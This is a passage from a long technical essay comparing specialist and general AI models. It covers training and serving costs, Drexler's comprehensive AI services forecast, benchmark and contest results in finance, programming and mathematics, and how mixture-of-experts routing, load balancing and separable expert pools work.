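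Starting all the specialists from one shared model would nevertheless help Drexler's case. Training a model of 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would use a tenth of the compute budget. The rest would be enough to train 100 copies, each on another 0.9 trillion tokens of specialist text. Before specialising, the shared model's loss would be only about 0.05 higher than the large model's, so the cut in perplexity needed to match the large model falls to 5% with either set of constants. The gain that Seto and colleagues measured would be enough if models nearly forty times as large gained as much. That is uncertain, because Seto and colleagues also found that larger models need more general training before splitting helps. Drexler mentions that fine-tuning an existing model reduces the resources needed for specialisation, and this seems to be the strongest form of his argument.

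### Data, routing and labour

At 20 tokens per parameter, 100 specialists need 100 trillion tokens, compared with 10 trillion for the single model. Seto and colleagues put the training runs of many leading open models at 4 to 30 trillion tokens, drawn from every subject. A single specialist's trillion tokens would fill about 7.5 million books of 100,000 words, and few domains have that much text. The specialists could share text or train on the same text repeatedly, but sharing makes them less specialised, and each repetition improves them less than the last.

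A user also can't draw on all 5 trillion parameters at once. If the router picks one specialist, the answer comes from only 50 billion parameters. Suppose the right specialist's loss is 0.05 lower than the large model's and a wrong specialist's is 0.30 higher. The router then has to be right more than six times in seven for the specialists to have a lower average loss than the large model.

An experiment by Seto and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much routing errors reduce accuracy. They made only two of the 16 specialists available, so many questions went to a model trained for something else. When the shared training phase took 10 billion of the 150 billion tokens, average accuracy fell from 56.9% to 53.9%. When it took 120 billion, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 59.6%. A long shared phase therefore reduces the harm from routing errors, because even the wrong specialist has learned the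 basics.

The labour of building specialist models grows with their number, however small they are. If each model takes six months of expert time, 100 models take 50 years of expert time and 10,000 take 5,000 years. Drexler concedes that the necessary experts work in universities, hospitals and engineering departments, not in AI companies, and that few of them know machine learning. He expects AI assistants to solve this by guiding experts through choosing data, designing tests and selecting an architecture.

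That may work where answers are easy to check, as they often are in software. In medicine, an assistant that can reliably check a cardiology model's answers may already contain most of the same knowledge, in which case the cardiology model adds less.

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, proposes shifting work from a large general model to small ones in *agents*, which are systems that carry out tasks by calling models and tools repeatedly. The developer records the requests that an agent sends to the large model, groups them into recurring tasks, and fine-tunes a small model for each task on 10,000 to 100,000 examples. The fine-tuning takes only a few hours on a graphics processor (GPU). But the large model has to exist first, so the compute used to train it should also be counted.

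### What the models cost to run

Small models have a clearer advantage after training. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 50-billion-parameter model needs a tenth of the compute of a 500-billion-parameter one. According to the NVIDIA paper, serving a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. The paper argues that agents mostly use models for narrow, repetitive work in a fixed format, which small models do well enough.

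Those savings depend on the hardware staying busy. A large general model can serve everyone's requests, while a specialist sits idle when nobody needs its subject. If the general model's hardware is busy 60% of the time and a specialist's only 6%, a tenfold saving per token disappears. Keeping all 100 specialists ready also takes ten times as much memory as the single model. The NVIDIA paper acknowledges this problem of idle capacity, adds that many cost estimates omit the staff who maintain the system, and treats the question as unsettled.

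*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends small models by default and large ones for the hardest cases. How much this saves depends on how many cases are hard. If the large model costs 20 times as much per request and handles one request in ten, it accounts for more than two thirds of the total cost.

The compute needed to run a model also affects how developers train small models. Training takes six operations per parameter per token and running takes two, so a model has used as much compute in service as in training once it has processed three times its training tokens. A developer who expects heavy use therefore has good reason to train a smaller model on more tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget, and that developers deliberately go far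 beyond it with small models. Seto and colleagues report training runs of 4 to 30 trillion tokens even for models under 7 billion parameters.

This is a serious problem for the estimate of 10,000 models, which allows each model of 5 billion parameters only 0.1 trillion tokens. If each one gets 10 trillion tokens, as many as the large model, then training compute is proportional to size, and the same compute would train only 100 of them. Together they would have 500 billion parameters, the same as the single model. Drexler cites Qwen3-8B as a sign of how strong small models can be, but Seto and colleagues list the Qwen family among those trained on trillions of tokens. Its strength is therefore poor evidence of what a model could do with the far fewer tokens in his calculation.

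Much of the other evidence for capable small models comes from general-purpose models. The NVIDIA paper cites Phi-3 small, which has 7 billion parameters and did about as well on tests of language understanding and common sense as models of the same generation with up to 70 billion. It also cites small models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. This method, called *distillation*, can produce either a specialist or a small generalist that needs no router. By late 2025, the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics processor were a year or less behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

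General models are also getting cheaper quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

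The rate was 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. It slows with time, from 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new to 4.7-fold two years later, perhaps because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Earlier estimates collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market.

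Suppose a hospital builds a drug checker that is ten times cheaper to run than a general model of the same quality. If the price of running a general model of that quality falls 13-fold a year, it will match the checker's current cost in about 11 months. At the slower rate of 4.7-fold a year, it will take about 18 months. Better hardware and training make specialists cheaper too, so the hospital can keep its advantage by rebuilding the checker on a newer base model, but it then has to pay experts to test it again.

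## How specialists have fared against general models

A hospital that builds its own drug checker also has to worry about accuracy, because the next general model may know more about drug interactions. Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that similar things have happened repeatedly in AI. Researchers build their own understanding of a subject into a program, and it helps at first. Then progress stalls, and a simpler method that uses far more computation overtakes it.

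In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same happened in Go about twenty years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Early computer vision programs looked for edges and simple shapes, but modern networks use almost none of those methods.

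This history is evidence against deciding in advance how a problem divides, but it is much weaker evidence against specialists. The 1997 program could only play chess, and it ran on special hardware. It relied on computation, as today's language models do, and so does a drug checker that learns from millions of prescriptions. Sutton also grants that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, which may be all that matters if the hospital expects to replace its checker in two years.

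The case for putting everything into one model also depends on *transfer*, meaning that learning about one domain improves a model's performance in others. For example, a translator who knows some chemistry will not confuse a salt solution with the solution to a puzzle. A lack of transfer may partly explain why the larger specialists that Seto and colleagues trained from scratch did badly, though each also had only a sixteenth of the compute. Transfer can also be negative, when learning about one domain worsens performance in another.

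### Drexler's forecast and what became of it

In 2019 it was reasonable to doubt that transfer between tasks would go very far. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) forecast that general ability would come from a growing collection of task-specific services, some of which would develop new ones. Drexler called this *comprehensive AI services*, and described all possible tasks as points in a space where similar tasks are neighbours, and each service as a tile that covers a region. The collection becomes generally intelligent as the tiles come to cover the space.

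Much of the argument for specialists came from human organisations. Chemists and accountants can train in parallel because neither needs much of what the other knows, and Drexler expected machine learning to work the same way. He expected diminishing returns from extending one system across all human knowledge, and found it hard to imagine what "single-system generalization" could mean on that scale.

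OpenAI's GPT-2 appeared soon afterwards. The 2023 essay *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that the forecast did not anticipate *foundation models*, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. In the essay's made-up example, automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion, so ten tasks cost $10 trillion. If a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs $1 billion, the same ten tasks cost just over $1 trillion. Automation would then arrive all at once when the general model is ready, instead of spreading slowly from one task to the next.

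The essay still allows a role for specialists, because a smaller adapted model is cheaper to run. It suggests that a model for translation could be much smaller than one doing a chief executive's job. It also points out that most of these specialists would be adapted from a few base models and could inherit their faults.

Drexler had expected specialised services to rely on specialised systems, but later conceded that one general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. The services were still distinct, however, and Drexler argued that a general model makes specialisation easier because developers can adapt it with a little training or just a prompt.

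The forecast was wrong about how developers would build AI and largely right about how they would package it.

 

According to the forecast, it would be surprising if one network architecture were best at proposing Go moves, identifying faces and translating English into French. General models now translate and interpret images, but Go programs are still separate. Drexler was more accurate about translation, which he described as a narrow service that would benefit from knowledge of psychology, history and engineering.

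Packaging one model as separate modules provides only some of the benefits that proponents of modularity want. A hospital could run its image reader, records system and drug checker as three copies of one model with different instructions. Staff could test each copy on its own job and change its instructions without touching the others. But if training introduced an error about kidney disease into the model, all three copies would share it.

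### Finance in 2023

BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture of financial and general text, was an early test of whether a large model should specialise. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared it with GPT-4, which had no special training in finance, and with small models that other researchers had fine-tuned for single tasks. BloombergGPT's scores come from its developers' paper.

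| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small model for that task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the sentiment of financial news | 86 | 51 | 84 |
| Judging sentiment towards a particular subject | 88 | 75 | 87 |
| Classifying headlines about commodities | 86 | 82 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 57 | 61 | 83 |
| Identifying relations between named entities | 47 | not tested | 56 |
| Answering linked questions about company reports | 76 | 43 | 61 |

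The last row gives the percentage of correct answers. The other rows give F1 scores out of 100, which rise when a model finds more of the right items and fall when it includes more false ones.

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks both were tested on. The exception was finding names, but BloombergGPT's financial training probably had little to do with that result, because GPT-NeoX, an older general model, did as well at it.

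BloombergGPT did well, however, against general models of its own generation. OPT-66B, which was slightly larger, scored 52 on the second task and 28 on the last, compared with 75 and 43 for BloombergGPT. BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, scored lower than BloombergGPT on all five. So the financial training helped, but that advantage no longer mattered once a much better general model appeared. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's size may explain its lead. OpenAI has not disclosed that size, so nobody can treat this as a matched comparison.

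The small models remained most competitive on tasks with a fixed set of labels and plenty of labelled examples. They were also brittle. The winning system for finding names scored 83 after training on similar agreements but 17 after training on general text, which was worse than GPT-4 with no examples. GPT-4 has since had several generations of successors, so these scores are out of date, but the same sequence of events occurred in programming.

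### Programming contests

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) sets six problems worth 100 points each and gives partial credit for solving easier versions, called subtasks. In 2024, OpenAI entered a specialist model, o1-ioi. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how OpenAI built it by giving its general model o1 further *reinforcement learning* that emphasized hard programming problems. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and training strengthens whatever scores well.

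Engineers then designed a contest strategy for the model by hand. They split each problem into subtasks and had the model write 10,000 solutions for each subtask. The model also wrote test inputs, and the system grouped programs that gave the same outputs on them. It ranked the groups, partly with a learned scoring function, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest subtasks.

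This scored 213 points, close to the middle of the field. Submitting 50 programs at random would have scored about 156. OpenAI later ran its next general model, o3, on the same problems with the same limit of 50 submissions. It scored 395.64, above the gold threshold of about 360. The model made about 1,000 attempts per problem, and OpenAI used a simple rule to choose among them, submitting the 50 on which the model had done the most computation.

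The original o1 had a rating of 1673 on the contest site Codeforces. Extra training on code raised that to 1807, and the full hand-built strategy raised it to 2214. The later o3 reached 2724 without such a strategy. It had learned some of the same tricks by itself, such as writing a slow but simple program to check the answers of a fast one. But o3 also had more reinforcement learning and, for the IOI test, newer training data, so its lead over a specialist version of an earlier model does not show that specialising is a mistake.

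At the 2025 finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), OpenAI solved all 12 problems, one more than the best human team. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad said the company used several general-purpose models together, without training any of them specifically for the contest or adding a special strategy for it (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Hand-built strategies have nevertheless come back. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IOI problems by generating, grouping and ranking many solutions from gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, report that NVIDIA scored 535.4 points a year later in an unofficial run during the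 IOI itself, compared with 498.27 for the top human contestant.

NVIDIA's system was a specialist in both senses, with a model fine-tuned on contest problems and a procedure designed for the contest. In each of the first four rounds, the model generated 200 solutions per problem, submitted ten varied ones, and used the scores to guide the next round. In the fifth round, it generated 1,000. Unlike o1-ioi, it was given all the subtasks at once and chose which to work on.

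The NVIDIA model's training data came from GLM-5.2, a general model. On single attempts at the 2025 problems, fine-tuning raised the NVIDIA model's score from 45.5% to 59.4% of the available points, while GLM-5.2 scored 66.0%. NVIDIA then compressed its model, which made it 3.7 times as fast but lowered its score to 52.8%. The full system beat every human even though its model scored lower per attempt than GLM-5.2, because it made many attempts, on up to 760 GPUs. It would be useful to see how GLM-5.2 performs in the same procedure, but the main results do not include that test.

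The late adjustments for the live contest may not have mattered much either. Five later runs of the standard version of the procedure with a code-tuned model averaged 521.72 points, and the live score fell within their range of 495.0 to 545.8.

Specialisation made up for smaller size more convincingly. The smaller NVIDIA model uses 3 billion parameters per token, and the larger one uses 55 billion. After training on contest problems, the smaller model scored 48.5% on the 2025 IOI, while the larger model scored 45.5% before such training. The smaller model was slightly behind on two other programming tests. The result supports the cost claim, though the training relied on 1.2 million worked examples written by a stronger model.

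As of late 2026, neither specialists nor general models have a clear lead. On the 2025 ICPC problems, NVIDIA's larger specialist solved an average of 9.6 out of 12 with repeated feedback, while OpenAI's general models had solved all 12 using an unknown amount of compute. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), an OpenAI system won both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July 2026 and solved two problems that none of the 12 human finalists solved. That win can't be credited to either approach without knowing how OpenAI trained the system.

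### The mathematics olympiad

Google DeepMind moved from specialists to a general model within a year. Its 2024 entry to the International Mathematical Olympiad used AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a system for geometry. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's latest AI models might bring us one step closer*, AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero, a reinforcement-learning method that had mastered chess and Go. The systems worked in formal languages, in which a program can check every step of a proof.

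AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. They needed two to three days of computation, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*, while human contestants work in sessions of four and a half hours.

In 2025 a version of Google's general model Gemini solved five problems and scored 35, within the time limit and in ordinary mathematical prose. Particle.news' *DeepMind and OpenAI AI Models Earn Gold Medal Scores* reports that an experimental OpenAI model got the same score. The problems were different and the underlying models were a year newer, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from dropping the formal languages. Those languages also allowed a program to verify AlphaProof's proofs, whereas people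 had to grade Gemini's, and the score doesn't reflect this advantage.

In July 2026 Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores in the maths olympiad, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Once systems reach full marks, we can't use the olympiad to judge which design is better.

BloombergGPT, o1-ioi and AlphaProof each led general models only briefly, which is roughly what one would expect from Sutton's essay. NVIDIA's result suggests that developers can get round this by specialising again whenever a better general model comes out, but they then need a pipeline that makes each round cheap.

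### Where specialists have kept their place

Language models have not replaced specialist systems in every field. AlphaFold learned from laboratory-measured protein structures and predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Weather models such as GraphCast learn from decades of atmospheric records and produce forecasts far faster than conventional physics simulations. A chess engine examines enormous numbers of positions before each move. Small vision and speech models run inside cameras and phones, where an answer has to arrive in a fraction of a second and there may be no connection to a data centre.

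Unlike the specialists in the contests above, AlphaFold and GraphCast became known for beating older specialised methods. Beating a physics simulation does not show how a general model would do with the same data and compute, so these successes establish that specialists are useful but not whether specialising was necessary.

Self-driving cars allow a more direct comparison, because engineers can build the same car with separate modules or a single model. Drexler described such cars as combinations of services for perception, planning and guidance. In a modular design, one module turns camera images into a list of objects with positions and speeds, another predicts where they will go, and a third plans a path. Engineers can test each module separately. But if the list contains only "pedestrian, 12 metres, standing still," the planner cannot take into account that the pedestrian was looking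 at a phone and edging towards the kerb.

An *end-to-end* design trains one network to go from images to steering. The network can use any detail that helps, but it is harder to find out why it braked. Developers can compromise by keeping separate stages but training them together, which preserves readable outputs between stages. The stages then adapt to one another, so engineers cannot replace one without retraining or at least retesting the rest. A fair safety comparison would need similar roads, sensors and amounts of driving data, and companies' fleets differ in all of these.

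Timing is a reason to divide the work in robots. A large model that interprets "clear the table" might take half a second to choose the next step. In that time, a hand holding a wet glass may have to adjust its grip about 50 times. Pairing a slow planner with a small, fast controller solves this problem. This divides the work by speed, but the two parts need not be independent. If developers train them together and they communicate through vectors that only those two networks can use, the parts are specialised but are not interchangeable modules.

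### What protects a specialist

Exact scoring is common in the areas where specialists do well. Predictions about proteins can be checked against laboratory measurements, weather forecasts can be checked against the actual weather, and chess games have definite results. But programming contests have exact scores too, and general models have done very well at them, because reinforcement learning can use a reliable score to improve any model, whether specialist or general.

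Specialists that work with data other than text are probably better protected from general models. Training on internet text gives a model little practice with data such as atmospheric pressure at thousands of points, so less of what it learns transfers. This advantage lasts only as long as developers of general models leave such data out of training. Specialists may keep their advantage longer on tasks that require fast responses, since faster chips help small models as well as large ones.

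A general model can also call a specialist. If a biologist asks an assistant how a mutation might affect a protein, the assistant can send the sequence to a structure predictor and explain the result. If the answer gets much worse without the predictor, this supports the weak version of the hypothesis, because the extra module helps in at least one respect, but the strong version would still need a matched comparison.

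By this standard, even o3's victory over o1-ioi offers some support for the weak version, because o3 wrote its own tests but used a code-execution tool to run them on an ordinary computer rather than working out the results itself.

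## Experts inside a single model

Many of the general models that compete with specialists contain experts themselves. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, call the mixture of experts a dominant architecture for large language models. DeepSeek-V3, an open mixture-of-experts model, has 671 billion parameters, and newer ones such as Kimi K2 have reached a trillion. Each is a single model, but its experts could still be modules if people can test or replace them separately.

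### How a mixture layer works

A language model is a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, and every layer updates that vector. A typical layer has an *attention* step, which brings in information from other tokens, and then a *feed-forward network*, which processes each token's vector separately. In a *dense* model, every token uses all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward network with a set of experts, and a router picks *k* of them for each token.

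Suppose a layer has four experts and *k* is 2. When a token's vector *x* arrives, four things happen.

1. The router calculates a score for each expert from *x*. Say the scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1.
2. A function called *softmax* turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. For an expert with score *r*ᵢ, the result is *p*ᵢ = exp(*r*ᵢ) / [exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂) + exp(*r*₃) + exp(*r*₄)]. Here the results are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03.
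3. The layer keeps the two largest and runs only experts 1 and 2. The other two do no calculation for this token.
4. The layer adds the two outputs, weighted by the router's numbers: *y* = 0.64 × *E*₁(*x*) + 0.24 × *E*₂(*x*).

Some models first rescale the two weights to add up to 1, which would make them 0.73 and 0.27. Many also have *shared experts*, which run for every token. Each layer has its own router and experts, and each router selects experts separately for each token. The word "kidney" may go to experts 1 and 2 in one layer and to experts 3 and 4 in the next, while the word after it goes to different experts.

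### Keeping every expert in use

Mixtures need load balancing to guard against module collapse and to keep the hardware busy, as Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Demons in the Detail*. Developers spread the experts of a large mixture over many GPUs, and a GPU that holds a popular expert keeps the others waiting.

The usual method is a second loss, which training minimises along with the prediction loss. For *N* experts it is

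balancing loss = *N* × (*f*₁*P*₁ + *f*₂*P*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*P*ₙ)

where *f* is the share of the router's selections that go to an expert and *P* is the average softmax value that the router gives it. With four experts in equal use, every *f* and *P* is 0.25 and the loss is 1. If experts 1 and 2 get all the selections and have average values of 0.5 and 0.3, the loss is 4 × (0.25 + 0.15) = 1.6. To bring it down, training lowers the router's values for the experts with high counts. Developers multiply this loss by a small number so that it doesn't overwhelm the prediction loss.

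Balancing makes the use of experts much more even, but not perfectly even. *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (2025) measured how far the busiest expert's load exceeded the average. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a small mixture-of-experts model, this excess settled at 6.14 times the average without the balancing loss and 2.48 times with it.

*Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes another method, which doesn't use the extra loss. The router adds a bias to each expert's score before choosing the top *k*. The training program lowers the bias for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

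### What mixtures save

Mixtures are attractive because they can store many parameters but use few of them for each token. *EMO* compares a dense model with a standard mixture at equal compute. Both used 1 billion parameters per token and trained on 130 billion tokens. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, the mixture scored 37.5% and the dense model 33.0%. The mixture needed much more memory because it stored 14 billion parameters in all.

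Tian and colleagues trained over 300 models to measure how many times more compute a dense model needs to reach the same loss as a mixture-of-experts model. They found that this ratio rises as the share of active experts falls and as total compute grows. An earlier study had found that the mixtures' advantage fades at larger sizes. Tian and colleagues attribute that result to the earlier study's fixed dataset, since mixtures do best with more text than dense models do.

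To check their formula, they trained a mixture with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion. They trained both on the same trillion tokens, and the mixture used about a seventh of the compute. The final training losses were about 0.01 apart, and the mixture averaged 45.5 across the benchmarks while the dense model averaged 44.0. But the mixture scored only 35.7 on a set of hard reasoning tasks, compared with 48.0 for the dense model.

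A stricter test also matches the total number of parameters. Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, did this with about 200 models of 2 billion parameters and over 50 of 7 billion. The mixtures did best when about 20% of their parameters were active, and at that level they beat dense models of the same size and compute. Because such a mixture does much less calculation per token, it processed 4.6 times as much text with the same compute.

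When Li and colleagues limited the mixture to the dense model's training text, they had to repeat that text several times. The mixture still had a lower loss than the dense model, but at 7 billion parameters it scored 24.6% on MMLU, a test of knowledge, compared with 32.9% when all its training text was new. Guessing would achieve about 25%. Its score on a Chinese counterpart of MMLU did not fall.

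Li and colleagues found that a level of 20% was best, while Tian and colleagues found that fewer active experts were always better, down to 0.8%. However, Tian and colleagues kept the calculation per token constant and added experts, so their sparser models were also larger. Li and colleagues kept the model size constant, so their sparser models did less calculation per token.

Both studies count operations rather than time. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) found in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* that on 512 GPUs the sparsest designs took 1.70 times as long per operation as the least sparse. This is because tokens have to be sent to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts, and because many small calculations use the chips less efficiently than a few big ones. For a budget of 32 GPUs over five days, the best design was therefore less sparse than a count of operations would suggest. A slowdown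 of 1.70 times would still leave most of a sevenfold saving, but Sarkar and colleagues compared mixtures only with one another, not with dense models.

A mixture of experts could save compute in both training and running even if none of its experts specialised in anything people would recognise.

### Experts that serve every subject

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for separate groups of experts for domains such as law and medicine in three trained models: OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They sorted the MMLU questions into nine domains and recorded how each layer's router distributed its weight at the last token of each question. They then selected the experts that ranked in the top *k* in more than 80% of the domains, and of these kept the ones with the highest and steadiest ranks.

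Every layer had between one and five such experts, which Wang and colleagues call a *standing committee*. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts received 70.5% of the routing weight. That was the highest share in any layer of any of the models, and the lowest was about 14%. The committees' average share across all layers was roughly 26% for OLMoE, 36% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 43% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. DeepSeek-V2-Lite also has two shared experts meant to handle common work in place of the others, but committees still formed among the others.

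In OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, common words such as "the," "which" and "suppose" regularly went to committee members, while technical terms were spread across many other experts. This looks like a division between general and specialized work, with no clear borders between subjects.

The committees matter to the models' answers. When Wang and colleagues switched off the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, accuracy fell from 39% to between 3% and 19%, depending on the layer. The model gave no answer in about a third of cases. However, they acknowledge that they did not switch off other experts for comparison, and removing any experts with that much weight might do similar damage.

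The evidence that the same experts serve every subject is also weaker than it looks. Multiple-choice prompts tend to end the same way whatever their subject, so similar routing at the last token is not very surprising. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages and again found small committees with large shares, but with partly different members. In the layer with the 70.5% share, only one of the four experts was on both committees. Small groups dominate in both analyses, but their membership seems to depend on the kind of text.

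A model could share a committee of experts across subjects and still have modules, just as separate programs often share a common library. A hospital could keep only the committee and the experts that handle medicine. This would work only if medical text relied on a small group of the remaining experts, which ordinary load balancing discourages.

### Why balancing spreads subjects out

*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the two purposes of the balancing loss can conflict. The hardware runs fastest with an even load, but the model may do better if experts specialise unevenly. How serious the conflict is depends on how much text is used to measure the balance.

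In training, each GPU works on a small batch that may contain only a few documents, often from one domain. Most training software calculates the balancing loss within each of these batches. Suppose one GPU has only computer code and another has only poetry, and the router sends code to experts 1 and 2 and poetry to experts 3 and 4. Every expert gets a quarter of the work overall, but on each GPU two experts do all of it, so the loss there is 4 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 2, twice the value for perfect balance. Training therefore pushes the router to send some code and some poetry to all four experts. If the software pools the counts from both GPUs first, the same routing has a loss of 1, and the router isn't pushed to change it.

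Qiu and colleagues compared the two methods. In a mixture with 15 billion parameters, pooling the counts raised the score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths problems, from 48.1% to 54.3%. Routing also differed clearly between subjects. With the usual method, no expert received more than 15% of the selections for code or maths, while with pooling, many received over 20% for maths. Balancing over a small random sample from the whole batch worked almost as well, so pooling helped because the text was more varied, not merely because it used more tokens. Pooling also slowed training, because GPUs had uneven loads at any given moment. A mixture with 43 billion parameters took 5.8% longer per step.

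*Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) reports that the balancing methods in Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3 produce marked specialisation by domain. Wang and colleagues, however, found standing committees in Qwen3-30B-A3B, among other models. These findings are compatible, since a few experts can serve every subject while others lean towards particular ones. For the experts that lean towards medicine to form a medical module, the model must also be able to handle medical text without the other experts.

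### Giving each document a pool of experts

*EMO* trains for this directly, using the fact that the words of one document usually share a subject. Each document has a pool of *d* experts in each layer, and every token in the document can use only experts from that pool. *EMO* needs no subject labels, unlike methods that merge separately trained experts.

To form the pool, the router first calculates its usual softmax values *p*ₜ(*i*) for each token *t* and expert *i*. It averages these over the document's *T* tokens and keeps the highest:

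pool = the *d* experts with the largest values of (1/*T*) × Σₜ *p*ₜ(*i*)

It then sets the values of all other experts to zero and rescales the rest:

new *p*ₜ(*i*) = *p*ₜ(*i*) / (sum of *p*ₜ(*j*) over all experts *j* in the pool)

Finally, each token goes to its top *k* experts in the pool. Suppose the averages for a document are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the pool size is three, so expert 4 is left out. A token with values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would normally go to experts 4 and 3. Its values for the first three experts are instead rescaled to 0.17, 0.33 and 0.50, so it goes to experts 3 and 2. Experts that are often in the same pool train on the same documents, so they come to cover the same subjects.

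This rule conflicts with balancing inside small batches, because it concentrates a document's tokens on a few experts while the balancing loss spreads them out. The conflict made training unstable in early runs. Balancing over counts pooled across batches, as Qiu and colleagues recommend, solved the problem, because different documents can use different pools of experts and together still use all of them.

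The pool size also varies randomly from one document to the next, from *k* experts to the full set. A model trained only with pools of 32 experts did well with 32 but poorly with other numbers. With all its experts available, it scored 33.6% on MMLU, while a version trained on random pool sizes scored 38.1%.

The main model has 128 experts in each layer, one of them shared, and uses eight for each token, so 1 billion of its 14 billion parameters are active at a time. The researchers trained it on 1 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a final phase. For comparison, they trained a standard mixture-of-experts model with the same architecture on the same text.

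To extract a part of the model for one subject, the researchers run some examples from that subject through it, rank the experts in each layer by their average softmax values, and delete the lower-ranked ones. Five examples work nearly as well as hundreds. The full model scored 42.8% on MMLU. With experts selected separately for each subject, it scored 41.4% keeping 25% of them and 39.9% keeping 12.5%. These are drops of about 1 and 3 points, compared with about 10 and 15 for the standard mixture.

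The extracted parts can also compete with small models built from scratch. After 130 billion tokens of training, a 32-expert part did as well as or better than a new 32-expert mixture, except on MMLU's "other" category, a collection of unrelated subjects. The researchers left this category out of their averages because it does not test use on a single subject. That is reasonable, but an extracted part might also do worse for a hospital whose questions range over drugs, billing and employment law.

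The routing shows why the new mixture can be separated into working parts. The researchers scored how similarly 24 kinds of web page used the experts, where 1 means identical use. Most pairs scored above 0.6 in the standard mixture and below 0.4 in the new one, especially in later layers. The standard mixture appears to have used pooled balancing too. If so, relaxing the balance is not enough to make a mixture separable.

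### What "matches" means

*EMO* reports that the full model "matches" the standard mixture. The scores, in percent, suggest a small cost.

| Test | Standard, 130 billion tokens | EMO, 130 billion tokens | Standard, 1 trillion tokens | EMO, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC9 (nine multiple-choice tests) | 60.1 | 59.1 | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Gen5 (five tests with written answers) | 51.0 | 49.2 | 59.7 | 57.9 |
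| MMLU | 37.5 | 38.1 | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 15.8 | 15.5 | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K | 5.2 | 4.2 | 13.9 | 12.0 |

At both training lengths, the new model is behind on four tests and slightly ahead on MMLU. The gap on GSM8K at 1 trillion tokens is about 25 questions and could be due to chance. The gap on Gen5 is probably real, because the test has nearly 40,000 questions and the gap is 1.8 points at both lengths, though another training run might give a somewhat different figure. The Gen5 gap is also larger than the loss on MMLU from deleting three quarters of the experts.

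The standard mixture gained 8.7 points on Gen5 between 130 billion and 1 trillion tokens. If each doubling of the training text added the same number of points, the standard mixture would have reached 57.9 with about 650 billion tokens. Separability may therefore have lowered the Gen5 score by as much as training on a third less text would have, but it did not lower the MMLU score.

### How far the parts are modules

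An extracted group of experts does an identifiable job, and people can test it without the rest of the model. Replacing a group is harder. In a preliminary trial, researchers fine-tuned a group of 32 experts and put it back into the full model. The full model improved, but it did not perform as well as the group alone. The experts also pass information through vectors that only their network uses, so a hospital could not move a medical group into a different company's model.

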